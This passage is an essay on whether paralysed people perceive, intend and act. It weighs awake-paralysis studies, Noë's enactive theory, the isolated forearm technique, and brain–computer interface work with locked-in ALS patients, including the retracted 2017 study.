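Being paralysed is often frightening, even for people who know what is happening. In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues gave ten anaesthesia professionals succinylcholine and then rocuronium, leaving one forearm unparalysed so that they could signal. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes how it felt. Succinylcholine produced a profound heaviness, while rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Many of the volunteers were anxious, and one thought that he or she was going to die. While they were awake, readings from a monitor that anaesthetists use to judge the depth of anaesthesia from brain activity fell as low as 44 out of 100, which is normal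 for a patient in surgery. Part of the signal such monitors pick up probably comes from the forehead muscles, which the drugs had paralysed.

These studies cover a few dozen people at most, many of them researchers with a stake in the result. But they span almost seventy years and several drugs, and none found that paralysis alone caused a loss of consciousness.

### Perceiving as a way of acting

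Philosophers are interested in these volunteers mainly because of Noë's theory of perception. Noë thinks all perceiving, including seeing, is like the way a blind person learns the layout of a cluttered room bit by bit, by moving around it and tapping with a cane. We know, without having to put it into words, how our movements change what we sense. For example, things look larger and sounds grow louder as we walk towards them. Noë calls this sensorimotor knowledge and holds that the ability to perceive consists partly in having it.

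Keefer (2009), in *Defending Noë's Enactive Theory of Perception*, explains the idea with Noë's example of a tomato. You see only the front, but the tomato looks whole and round. On Noë's account, the far side is present in your experience because you know that walking round the tomato would bring it into view. This knowledge is practical, like knowing how to dance, and a dancer need not be able to put any of it into words. A distant star looks like a speck from wherever you stand, so Keefer concludes that, on this theory, we don't experience every visible thing as having a hidden side.

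That perceiving depends on bodily skill could mean at least three things, from the strongest to the weakest:

- Perceiving requires moving at the time.
- Perceiving requires being able to move at the time.
- Perceiving requires practical knowledge of how movement changes what one senses, gained by having moved.

I'll call these the movement claim, the ability claim and the knowledge claim. They differ from the enactive claim that experience needs a living body, which paralysis cannot test because a paralysed body is alive.

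Noë's writings support more than one of the three claims. He calls perception "a kind of skillful activity on the part of the animal as a whole", which sounds like the movement claim. But in a later article he denied that he or the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, who developed the theory with him, thinks action is necessary for experience. Kenneth Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness: Don't Give Up on the Brain*, quotes passages of both kinds and judges that Noë has argued most extensively for the knowledge claim.

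### Aizawa's argument from paralysis

Aizawa is a philosopher and one of Noë's most persistent critics. Aizawa (2006), in *Understanding the embodiment of perception*, grants that perceiving obviously needs a body in one sense, since something has to turn light and sound into nerve signals. He denies that it needs bodily skill. Stated against the movement claim, his argument from paralysis has three premises:

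1. If perceiving requires moving, then nobody who is completely unable to move perceives anything.
2. People under complete neuromuscular blockade are completely unable to move.
3. Some of them see, hear and feel.
4. Therefore, perceiving does not require moving.

Premise 1 only spells out the movement claim, and the volunteers' reports support premise 3. A defender of the movement claim might reject premise 2 because the cuff protected one hand from paralysis. But Smith had no protected hand, and there is no obvious reason why someone's ability to move a finger should preserve their sight.

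A better objection is that vision seems to need eye movement, because an image held perfectly still on the retina with optical equipment fades from view within seconds. A paralysed eye probably still moves a little with the pulse and the ventilator. But the fading shows that the light falling on the retina has to change, and somebody else could change it by moving the picture, so the eye's own movements can be replaced as a cause of seeing.

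Anthony Morse, whose comments Aizawa reports, defends the movement claim differently. He says that action can be imagining or mentally simulating a movement, which paralysed people can do. But if simulated movement counts as action, the claim is about what happens in the brain, and Aizawa does not dispute that perceiving depends on the brain.

The same argument works against the ability claim if "moving" is replaced with "being able to move". Noë considered an objection of this kind in 2004 and replied that quadriplegics can still move their eyes and head and use a wheelchair. Aizawa points out that quadriplegia is not complete paralysis. The volunteers could not move even their eyes, so the argument refutes the ability claim if "able" means able there and then. But "able" also has a looser sense, in which a pianist can play the piano even while her hands are tied. In that sense the volunteers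 never lost the ability to move, and the ability claim becomes hard to distinguish from the knowledge claim.

### What paralysed people keep

Aizawa's argument does not refute the knowledge claim, because a drug that acts on the muscles does not make people forget how things look as they walk round them. According to Keefer, Aizawa foresaw this reply and argued that both of Noë's possible answers fail. Noë could say that paralysed people use merely theoretical knowledge, but he denies this elsewhere. Or he could say that they still exercise their skills through whatever movement they have left, but complete blockade leaves them none. Keefer answers that practical knowledge does not become theoretical just because someone cannot exercise it. This seems right, since a swimmer on dry land still knows how to swim.

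Aizawa also objects that a retreat to knowledge gives up the more interesting idea of embodiment, and he has a point. Noë presented his view as a challenge to the idea that perception happens in the brain. If a motionless person sees because of what her past movements taught her, that knowledge could be stored entirely in her brain. Someone who thinks perception is a brain process could accept this with little change to their view.

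Defenders of Noë have a better argument if they look at what the volunteers tried to do. O'Regan says that people can be engaged in a skill without acting at that moment, just as an explorer is still an explorer while he rests overnight in his tent. The volunteers who aimed their eyes at a face did more than rest, and their attempts changed what they saw. People whose limbs are tired or partly paralysed also say that moving them takes great effort. *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993) reports that some researchers took this as a sign that we sense the brain's commands directly. So perception does use information about what the perceiver is trying to do. But the volunteers still saw the room between attempts, so the attempts may only influence what people see, as lip-reading influences what they hear in Prinz's example.

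Gangopadhyay (2010), in *Experiential blindness revisited*, accepts that Aizawa and his co-author Fred Adams have exposed limitations in Noë's theory, but still defends a strong dependence between perception and action. In her view, ongoing sensorimotor activity substantially constrains what a person perceives. The shifting scenes under paralysis fit this view well if trying to move counts as sensorimotor activity, but if only actual movement counts, it is puzzling that vision under paralysis was so nearly normal.

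Pandit discusses the anatomist Ray Guillery's theory that consciousness arises from movement. In this theory, lower parts of the brain start a response to a stimulus and send the cortex both the sensory signal and a copy of the command. If the movement produces the feedback that the brain expects, the cortex has little to do. If it doesn't, the cortex has to respond and becomes aroused. Pandit infers that paralysis should make the brain more alert, because every attempt to move fails. He admits that he is fitting the theory to known facts, that it has not yet led to a testable prediction, and that Guillery's view of consciousness is controversial. The theory makes experience depend on commands and feedback inside the nervous system, so it can allow for people who are conscious but cannot move.

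### Seeing without the skill

To test the knowledge claim, we need a person whose eyes and visual brain work normally but who lacks sensorimotor knowledge. If Noë is right, that person should have what he calls experiential blindness, which means having visual sensations without seeing. He offers two examples.

Some people blind since birth or infancy have an operation in adulthood that lets light reach the retina properly. One such patient, S.B., lost his effective sight at about ten months old and received corneal grafts at 52. When the bandages came off, he heard the surgeon's voice, turned towards it and saw a blur. He worked out that it must be a face because he knew that voices come from faces. Noë thinks S.B. had visual sensations but did not know how they would change as he moved. He concedes that S.B.'s visual system may instead have failed to develop properly without use, in which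 case the sensations themselves were abnormal.

For this reason Noë puts more weight on experiments with distorting goggles, which give healthy eyes sharp images from the wrong direction. A man known as K, who wore prisms for the psychologist Ivo Kohler, saw walls slant, a truck bend and houses seem to topple whenever he moved his head. People who keep such goggles on and move about gradually adapt, and when they take them off their vision is disrupted again. Noë says that K had lost his grasp of how movement changes the light reaching his eyes, since the light itself was perfectly good.

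Prinz answers that people in these goggles never report being blind. As long as they keep still, they see normally except that things are the wrong way round, and after a bad throw they can use what they see to aim better. He thinks the distortions appear because we constantly picture what we are about to see, and in goggles the picture is wrong. He also doubts that adaptation turns the image back round. More likely, people learn to reach the other way, as we do when combing our hair in a mirror. Brain studies of adaptation find the crucial changes in areas that deal with the body, not in the visual cortex.

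Adams and Aizawa say that losing a skill could disturb vision even if the skill were only a cause of seeing. Keefer replies that they have no workable account of which processes make up perception, and argues that their proposed tests would count little more than the eye's light-sensitive cells as part of it. His criticism may be correct, but it would not establish Noë's view, because the distinction between a cause and a part does not depend on those tests. K could still recognise trucks and trees, and Noë himself says that the goggles do not cause total experiential blindness. They therefore cannot show that a person without any sensorimotor knowledge would see nothing.

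### The kittens that rode

In his book, Noë cites Held and Hein's experiment with the walking and riding kittens as evidence that perceivers learn how movement affects sensation only by moving themselves.

The riders failed to avoid an apparent drop, but they were not blind. Held and Hein reported that the riders' pupils reacted to light and that their eyes followed moving objects. In a later experiment, published in 1970, Hein, Held and Gower let each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with only the other open. Afterwards the kittens could guide their movements by sight only with the eye that had been open while they walked. Each kitten had learned what happens when it moves, but it lacked a working connection between one eye and its legs, which looks more like a problem in steering than in seeing.

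The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the riders had been bored. They kept kittens from walking about but gave them toy cars running round a track to watch, and these kittens did learn to avoid an apparent drop. If they were right, moving may help a young animal mainly by making it pay attention, which watching something lively can also do. The kitten experiments therefore support the idea that moving is a good way to learn to use one's eyes, but not that it is the only way.

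The human volunteers had decades of practice behind them, so they cannot tell us what would happen to someone who had never moved.

### Whether the volunteers only seem to remember

Smith described his experience after the drug had worn off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has raised two doubts that affect how much we can learn from such reports.

*Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976) suggests that a sleeper's brain might compose a dream unconsciously and put it straight into memory, so that the sleeper wakes with a vivid memory of an experience that never took place. Someone could argue that Smith's brain likewise recorded the voices and pinpricks while he was unconscious, leaving him to "remember" them later. His accurate account would not settle the matter, since an unconscious recording could also be accurate.

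The volunteers who had one hand free answered questions sensibly while they were paralysed, so they did not have to rely on memory. Extending Dennett's suggestion to them would mean that a person can understand a question, consult her feelings and reply without being conscious. That would cast equal doubt on whether anyone who answers a question in the ordinary way is conscious.

Dennett's other doubt concerns lost memories. *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978) recounts how doctors once used curare alone for surgery and dismissed patients' complaints, until an experiment proved the patients right. Dennett then imagines mixing curare with a drug that causes amnesia. A patient given the mixture would lie still during surgery and not complain afterwards. To observers it would look like a perfect anaesthetic, but few people would agree to be operated on with it.

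Etomidate, a drug that puts patients to sleep and impairs memory, affects memory partly by a different route from the one that causes sedation. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes a study in which mice bred without one type of receptor kept their memories under etomidate but were sedated as much as other mice. People can also forget pain that they showed clearly at the time. Propofol, the usual drug for starting an anaesthetic, often stings as it goes in. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* found that only about 10 per cent of patients remembered the pain the next day, although many more had reacted to it.

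### Asking patients during surgery

If patients can be awake and forget it, the anaesthetist has to ask them during the operation. In the 1970s Michael Tunstall devised a way to do so, the isolated forearm technique:

1. The anaesthetist gives the patient the anaesthetic.
2. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff round one upper arm, tightly enough to stop the blood.
3. The paralysing drug goes into the other arm, and the blood carries it to muscles everywhere except below the cuff.
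4. Once the drug has bound to the muscles and cleared from the blood, the cuff can come off. Electrical stimulation of the nerves to each hand confirms that one hand still works and the other does not.
5. The anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze a hand, and then to squeeze twice if there is pain.
6. If the patient responds, the anaesthetist deepens the anaesthetic.

The technique detects what researchers call connected consciousness, in which the patient is aware of something in the surroundings. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports its use at six hospitals, just after doctors had put the breathing tube into the windpipe. Of 260 patients, 12 (4.6 per cent) responded to the command, and five of those signalled pain. The researchers questioned 253 of the patients after surgery, and none remembered anything.

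Because the patients who responded tended to be young, Richard Lennertz and colleagues next studied 338 people aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals in six countries. According to Medical Xpress' *During general anesthesia, one in ten people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), 11 per cent responded to commands, and about half of those signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly recalled the surgery. Thirteen per cent of women responded, compared with 6 per cent of men. Patients who kept receiving anaesthetic between losing consciousness and having the tube inserted were less likely to respond. In *Noradrenergic suppression to reduce electroencephalographic arousal after intubation* (2025), Kramer, Payne and colleagues suspect that most anaesthetics do not sufficiently suppress the brain's noradrenaline system, which promotes wakefulness.

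*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a much higher figure from an analysis of 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 per cent) responded at some point. But some forearm studies deliberately keep the anaesthetic light, so the two multicentre studies are a better guide to ordinary surgery. Those two studies tested patients only around the time the tube went in, so they may have missed responses later in the operation.

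Very few patients remember being awake. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* covers 61,436 patients, almost all of whom had a bedside visit within a day of the operation. Nineteen said they had been aware, and a committee accepted 16 of the accounts, or about one in 3,800 patients. A British national audit found a lower rate, one in 8,000 when doctors used paralysing drugs and one in 136,000 when they did not. The studies of responding and of remembering included different patients, but the large gap between their rates suggests that cases like Dennett's forgetful patient are common.

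Pandit declines to say whether the squeezes are voluntary or signs of consciousness. He points out that patients with a free forearm hardly ever move it to attract attention, even during surgery, yet they move it when asked. By contrast, in two trials covering 300 patients who had no paralysing drug, some moved when the surgeon cut, but none moved to command. Lennertz's team also read out nonsense sentences as a check. Thirteen patients responded to the command and not to the nonsense, while four did the reverse, so a few squeezes were probably accidental. Squeezing twice to report pain is harder to explain away, because the patient has to understand the question and notice how she feels.

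Patients who remember often say the paralysis was the worst part. In the British audit, lasting psychological harm occurred only in those who had received a paralysing drug. They found being unable to move more distressing than pain, which was at least familiar, and some felt entombed. A doctor whose own anaesthetic failed to reach her vein felt the cold iodine on her abdomen and realised that she was going to feel the operation. Patients in intensive care, who may be paralysed for much longer, often remember it too, according to Johnson's *Patients' Recollections of Therapeutic Paralysis in the ICU*.

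## Locked-in syndrome and lasting loss of movement

A paralysing drug wears off within hours, so studies of volunteers and surgical patients cannot show what years without movement do to a mind. The best evidence on that comes from people with locked-in syndrome. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which differ in how much movement the patient keeps.

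| Form | Movement left | Evidence of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Some movement besides the eyes, such as a finger | The patient's own reports |
| Classic | Blinking and vertical eye movement | The patient's own reports, usually letter by letter |
| Complete, or total | None that anyone can detect | Reports from before the last movement failed, the known damage, brain recordings |

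Classic locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. Nearly all the fibres that carry commands from the brain to the face, throat and limbs run through this small area. The nerve that drives blinking and vertical eye movement starts higher up, so the stroke misses it. The cells that keep the cortex awake lie further back and are often undamaged too. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* lists head injuries and tumours as other causes.

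Motor neurone disease can also cause locked-in syndrome, but more slowly. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), its most common form, the nerve cells that control the muscles die over several years. The breathing muscles fail too, so only patients who accept a ventilator live long enough to become locked in. The eye muscles usually keep working longest, but some patients eventually lose those as well.

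In classic locked-in syndrome, the evidence of consciousness is as good as it is for anyone who talks, but it takes longer to collect. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet.

All the evidence of consciousness in complete locked-in syndrome is indirect. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that consciousness survives the loss of the last eye movement. This is hard to dispute for the day after the loss, since a patient who was communicating the day before has probably not lost consciousness because an eye muscle failed. It becomes less certain as the disease progresses over the following months. It is also less certain after a stroke that removes eye movement from the start, because the damage then reaches the part of the brainstem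 that helps keep people awake, and the patient may never have communicated since the injury.

Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, point out that doctors have no agreed clinical definition of complete locked-in syndrome and in practice go by whether the patient can communicate. "Complete" therefore describes what observers have managed to detect, and with a more sensitive instrument doctors might move a patient back into the classic group.

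### Whether purposeful thought dies out

A brain–computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, so that a person can choose letters without moving. In 2008 the psychologists Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer pooled results from 35 severely paralysed patients, most of them with ALS, who had trained on such systems. Patients with worse paralysis did worse on average, but only because the seven who were completely locked in could not communicate even a yes or no. Among the other 28, the degree of paralysis made no difference. Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that people lose goal-directed thinking when their intentions never have any effect.

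The reasoning comes from research on instrumental learning, in which animals learn from the results of what they do. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it often. If the food stops coming, the rat presses less and less and finally gives up, a process that psychologists call extinction. The hypothesis extends this to intentions:

1. Responses that bring wanted effects persist, and responses that never bring them die out.
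2. Forming an intention is a response of this kind.
3. In complete paralysis, intentions never bring their wanted effects.
4. Therefore, after long enough in complete paralysis, a person stops forming intentions.

*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, including Birbaumer, 2024) connects this with an older theory, also held by James, that the idea of an action grows out of perceiving one's own movements. A person plans an action, compares its effect with the one she expected, and adjusts the plan. She cannot make that comparison if her plans never have any effect.

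If the hypothesis is right, losing bodily control eventually destroys the capacity for mental action as well. Experience could outlast both, so the person might still hear the radio and feel an itch, but she would fail every test that required her to try to do something.

Birbaumer's group also drew support from animal experiments. Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, describe early reports that rats paralysed with curare could learn to control automatic body functions for a reward. Later researchers could not repeat the result, and the group inferred that this kind of voluntary learning needs at least some working muscle. They also cite a patient who, after losing the last of his movement, could not communicate through an interface with electrodes on the surface of his brain. They call their account highly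 speculative and admit that basing a theory on failures is risky.

The rats are weak support, because failing to learn control of its internal organs is little evidence that a creature has stopped wanting things. Premise 3 is also doubtful, because some intentions have their effects inside the mind. A paralysed woman can try to remember a song and enjoy it when it comes back to her, or work out a sum and get the answer. Only her intentions to change something outside her go unrewarded, and even then her carers will sometimes happen to do what she wants. Extinction in animals is also seldom permanent. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever soon starts again when the food returns, so a paralysed person's intentions might revive once they began to work.

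The seven patients might also have failed for more ordinary reasons. Most patients in the 2008 analysis had trained to control slow shifts in the brain's electrical potential. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* notes that each such response takes about five seconds and that the training can tire patients. Many other systems require the user to look at a screen, but a completely locked-in person cannot aim her eyes, and her corneas may dry out. Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state*, concluded that an interface could still use only hearing and the sense of body position.

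ALS can damage the frontal lobes as well as the motor nerves, impairing planning and attention in some patients. In *The Elusive Goal of BCI-based Communication with CLIS-ALS Patients*, Grosse-Wentrup argues that interface designers have to allow for a broad range of changes in these patients' brains and thinking. Many completely locked-in patients also sleep and wake at irregular times, so researchers may test them when they are half asleep, even in the afternoon. In the 2017 study, patients did worse when their EEG, the electrical recording from the scalp, showed more slow theta waves, which the group attributed to lower alertness.

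If any of these explanations is right, better equipment or a better-timed session should sometimes succeed, but if the extinction hypothesis is right, a person who has been completely paralysed for long enough should fail with any equipment. Chaudhary's group accepted in 2017 that one mentally intact, completely locked-in patient who learned to control an interface at will would disprove the extinction hypothesis.

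### The report of 2017 and its retraction

Birbaumer's group thought it might be possible to communicate with patients despite extinction. A person who hears "Berlin is the capital of France" thinks "no" without trying, so someone who had lost voluntary effort might still produce the thought. The group read statements like this to four patients with ALS. Two were completely locked in, and two were nearly so and had no reliable way to communicate. Sensors on the head used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen over the front and centre of the brain, and software sorted the changes into yes and no. The group reported that more than 70 per cent of the answers were correct. Even if this had been true, it would not have counted against the extinction hypothesis, because the method was meant to work without voluntary control.

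Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He found that the group had averaged over trials and sessions before comparing "yes" with "no", leaving only the variation between sensors. Neighbouring sensors record nearly the same thing, so tiny differences looked significant. When he shuffled the trials at random, so that "yes" and "no" meant nothing, the group's method still found a significant difference in all ten shuffles. His own classifier was right 49.4 per cent of the time and did no better than chance on any of the 42 days.

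The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found in September 2019 that Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary had committed misconduct. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct*, they had not filmed all the sessions, though they claimed to have, and had left out much of the data without making this clear. The DFG did not rule on whether completely locked-in patients can communicate. The journal retracted the paper that December. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2019), the researchers refused to sign and stood by their results. Birbaumer took the DFG to court, and the two sides settled in 2022. The DFG states that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023 and that the court had made no final finding on the allegations.

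Spüler concluded that nobody had yet produced sound evidence of communication from a completely locked-in patient. He also questioned the usual assumption that these patients think normally. Alpha waves dominate the EEG of healthy people at rest, but in some late-stage patients the dominant rhythm had slowed to theta, which could mean impaired thinking or an altered state of consciousness. His warning was reasonable in 2019, but the retracted paper doesn't support it, because a method that cannot detect answers gives the same result whether or not the patient is answering.

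### A patient who learned to spell

Chaudhary, Birbaumer and other researchers published a much stronger case in 2022. The patient, a German man born in 1985, learned in 2015 that he had a form of motor neurone disease. From 2016 he relied on a ventilator and a feeding tube. He communicated first with an eye-tracker, then with eye movements that his family read, then through electrodes that picked up those movements. He foresaw that he would lose control of his eyes, so he asked for another way to communicate and used his eyes to consent to brain surgery while he still could. In March 2019, weeks after he last used the eye electrodes successfully, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the areas of his cortex that control movement.

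For almost three months the implant was useless. The researchers asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, and found no consistent signal. On day 86 they changed the method:

1. A computer measured how fast a few of his brain cells were firing and played a tone that rose and fell with the rate.
2. He heard a high or low target tone and tried to match it. He could change the pitch at the first attempt and matched a target for the first time on day 98.
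3. Holding the tone high came to mean yes, and holding it low meant no.
4. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he chose among them. He was spelling freely from day 106.

In the practice blocks just before spelling, he matched the target in 86.6 per cent of 5,700 trials. The team held sessions on 135 days and tried the speller on 107 of them. Spelling was harder, and he produced text that three raters found intelligible on 44 of those 107 days. He averaged about one letter a minute.

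On his second day of free spelling, he thanked Birbaumer and his team. He asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, for socks but no shirt at night, for a head massage from his mother, and for beer, which went in through his tube. He wanted an album by the band Tool played loudly. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and asked him to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also suggested improvements to the software.

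The raters were three of the study's authors, and the researchers chose which blocks counted as intelligible. Two of the team had also recently been found at fault over the earlier paper. But sentences are much harder to produce by accident than yes-or-no answers. The speller had 30 options, so random choices would produce a given string of ten letters about once in 590 trillion attempts. He averaged 131 characters on the days when his output made sense.

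Whether he was completely paralysed is less clear. When the researchers rechecked recordings from his eyes, they found small differences between yes and no that showed up only over tens of trials. These differences were no use for communication. Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that he was completely locked in, but they accept that a more sensitive test might have found some movement under his control.

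Silvoni and colleagues agree that he learned a new skill after losing all useful movement, and say the extinction hypothesis needs reformulating. They also point out that he had been completely locked in for only about four months before he succeeded, that he already knew the layout of the speller, and that he had a supportive family. They now think social circumstances matter as well as the length of the paralysis. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since anyone who succeeds may not have been paralysed for long enough. After day 106 the man could no longer serve as a test, because his intentions were having effects again. The case does refute the claim that purposeful thought needs some useful movement at the time.

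The case also bears on Noë's theory that perceiving requires being able to move. By the last sessions reported, in June 2020, the man had gone about sixteen months without useful movement. He could still follow a spoken alphabet, and his request to have his hands placed directly on his stomach suggests that he could still feel where they were. This tests the theory over a longer period than any drug study could.

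### Other patients and other interfaces

Kübler and Birbaumer had left open whether a patient who learned to use an interface while locked in could keep the skill after becoming completely locked in. The patient in the case that Chaudhary's group cited lost it. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes three people with late-stage ALS who, over 27 months, used a system that detected the brain's response to flickering green and blue lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3 per cent. One of them became completely locked in during that time and continued to answer yes-or-no questions with the system.

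An interface that needs no surgery would make such cases easier to find. In *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025), Liu, Racz and colleagues worked with a 58-year-old man with ALS whose last small movements of the eyebrows, eyes and cheeks had become useless by March 2024. They put 32 electrodes on his scalp and asked him to answer yes by finding a mental state that made his brain waves bigger, or no by letting them settle. A tone gave him feedback. They stopped some runs early when he showed signs of losing interest, such as yawning.

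Liu's patient answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether a year has 1,000 days, better than chance in two sessions and at chance level in the other two. He seemed to do better on questions about his own care. All four of his answers to these in the last session counted as correct, but someone guessing would get all four right one time in 16. There was also no independent record of the right answers. An answer counted as correct if his carer rated her confidence in it as high, so a plausible guess could pass. He may well have meant his message that his lower back hurt and he wanted a massage, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for the man who spelled out his requests. No doctor had formally diagnosed Liu's patient as completely locked in.

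People who keep some movement do far better. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that a man with ALS whose attempts to speak were very hard to understand reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Silvoni and colleagues say that his success has no bearing on the extinction hypothesis because he could still move his eyes and neck.

*Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a woman with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years. She relied on it more as she lost control of her eyes, but eventually she lost control of the implant too. Mariska Vansteensel's team, which had followed her from the start, found no fault in the device, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain had shrunk. Other explanations are possible, but researchers who met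 her only at that stage might have concluded that she had stopped thinking.

### Whether an interface finds agency or creates it

The German patient seems to have been an agent before day 106, with goals he could pursue in thought but had no way to act on. The interface gave him that way, but the implant only counted the firing of brain cells and played a tone. To change the tone on day 86, he had to understand what the researchers wanted and try to do it. The thanks he spelled on day 107 went to a man he had met years before, and the album was one he already knew.

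The tone-matching alone is weak evidence of elaborate intentions, because training could have created the ability. In 1969 the physiologist Eberhard Fetz taught monkeys to raise and lower the firing of cells in the cortex for a reward, and nobody would take that alone as proof that they had elaborate intentions. The man's spelling is stronger evidence, because nobody rewarded him for choosing those particular words, and he used them to ask for things that were not part of the training, such as socks.

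Continuous agency is the simpler explanation, though the case does not completely rule out that his intentions died out and success revived them, as a defender of extinction might argue. He had asked for the surgery himself only months earlier, and during the 86 days of failure he could not have shown his intentions even if he had them. This reasoning becomes weaker as the gap between a person's last message and first success grows.

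Software that predicts words raises a different doubt, because it can turn a vague signal into a fluent sentence that the user did not quite choose. The German patient's messages came out letter by letter and full of mistakes, which suggests that the software was not composing them, since it would have made fewer spelling errors. As language software does more of the writing, researchers will need to check that users can reject a sentence as well as accept one.

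Failure with an interface is much weaker evidence than success. The man produced nothing readable for almost three months, and if the team had stopped then, he would have been recorded as another patient who could not use an interface.

### How locked-in people rate their lives

*Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2026) calls locked-in syndrome one of the most feared end points of ALS. People living with it often describe their lives more favourably than that fear suggests.

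In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published the best-known survey. They wrote to 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome, and 91 (54 per cent) replied. They excluded 26 replies with missing answers and analysed the other 65. People rated their well-being on a scale from the worst time in their lives to the best time before the illness, and 47 (72 per cent) came out as happy. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives more of the answers. Eighty-two per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships, but only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their social participation. Fifty-eight per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia.

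The 47 respondents who said they were happy were only 28 per cent of the people Bruno's team wrote to, and nobody knows how those who didn't answer felt. Someone in despair may be less likely to join an association or fill in its questionnaire. Respondents needed a means of communication and usually a helper, and may not have wanted to tell that helper how bad things were. The survey could not include anyone who was completely locked in.

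In ALS, patients' choices about ventilation also affect who becomes locked in. Silvoni and colleagues report that up to 95 per cent of patients in the United States do not choose the windpipe opening used for long-term ventilation, and so die before they become locked in. Those who live on are largely people who wanted to. This affects how we should read *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019), which found that some of the 19 locked-in patients with ALS interviewed in Poland had a high sense of well-being.

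Later work suggests that the French results hold over time. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compared the answers of 39 patients in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a quality of life that was stable or had improved, and their level of disability in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. People who died in between could not answer the second time, so these figures too probably overrepresent people who were doing well. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed the research and found that patients rate their lives more positively than relatives and carers assume.

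People can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer a good deal. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff about it.

### Damasio's suggestion

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), the neurologist Antonio Damasio suggested a physical cause for the striking calm that many locked-in patients seemed to show. He thinks emotions are largely changes in the body, such as a racing heart or tense muscles, and that feelings arise when the brain senses those changes. In the classic syndrome, the brain still receives signals from the body, but damage to the pons blocks many of the commands that would produce the changes. A frightening thought would then cause a weaker bodily reaction, so the patient would feel less fear.

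The contrast with paralysed surgical patients fits his idea. The drugs that paralyse them leave the brain's control of the heart and gut largely intact, and those who remember being awake often describe terror. But they also had no warning and no idea when it would end, which would frighten anyone. Francesca Pistoia and colleagues found in 2010 that locked-in patients were worse than healthy people at recognising negative facial expressions. This gives some support to the idea that the body contributes to emotion, though recognising fear in someone else is different from feeling it.

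Other findings point to adaptation. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, whereas calm caused by blocked commands should set in as soon as the stroke had done its damage. The link with time may partly reflect the earlier deaths of the unhappiest patients. Unhappy respondents reported more anxiety than happy ones, so the lesion does not prevent distress. Patients with ALS can be content too, although their disease mainly kills motor nerve cells and leaves much of the nervous control of the heart and gut in place. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, starting in the first weeks after a stroke, would help to separate these explanations.

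## Acting in thought alone

Jean-Dominique Bauby composed each passage of his memoir in his head and learned it by heart before his assistant arrived to take it down. He was writing, though an observer would have seen only a man lying still. Counting backwards from 100 in sevens is also a mental action, as are listening for a particular footstep in the corridor and imagining a game of tennis on request.

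Some thoughts merely occur, as when a tune goes round in one's head or a name comes back an hour after one has stopped trying to remember it. A person can also run through the same tune on purpose, to find out how the second verse goes. The difference is control. People can usually start a mental action when asked, keep it up for a reason and stop when they like, and they can try and fail. None of this requires muscles. Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, are very sceptical about mental action in unresponsive patients, but accept that someone who wakes during surgery, still paralysed, could in theory engage in mental activity exactly as anyone else does.

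### Whether being awake takes mental action

Philosophers disagree about how much mental action goes on in ordinary life, and about whether anyone could be awake without it. The British philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy argued in *Consciousness and the World* (2000) that nobody could. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Someone who is awake can keep track of what is happening around him and of what he is thinking, and can usually say why he is thinking it.
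2. He can do so only if his thoughts follow one another in a way that makes sense to him.
3. Thoughts follow one another in this way only if the thinker guides them.
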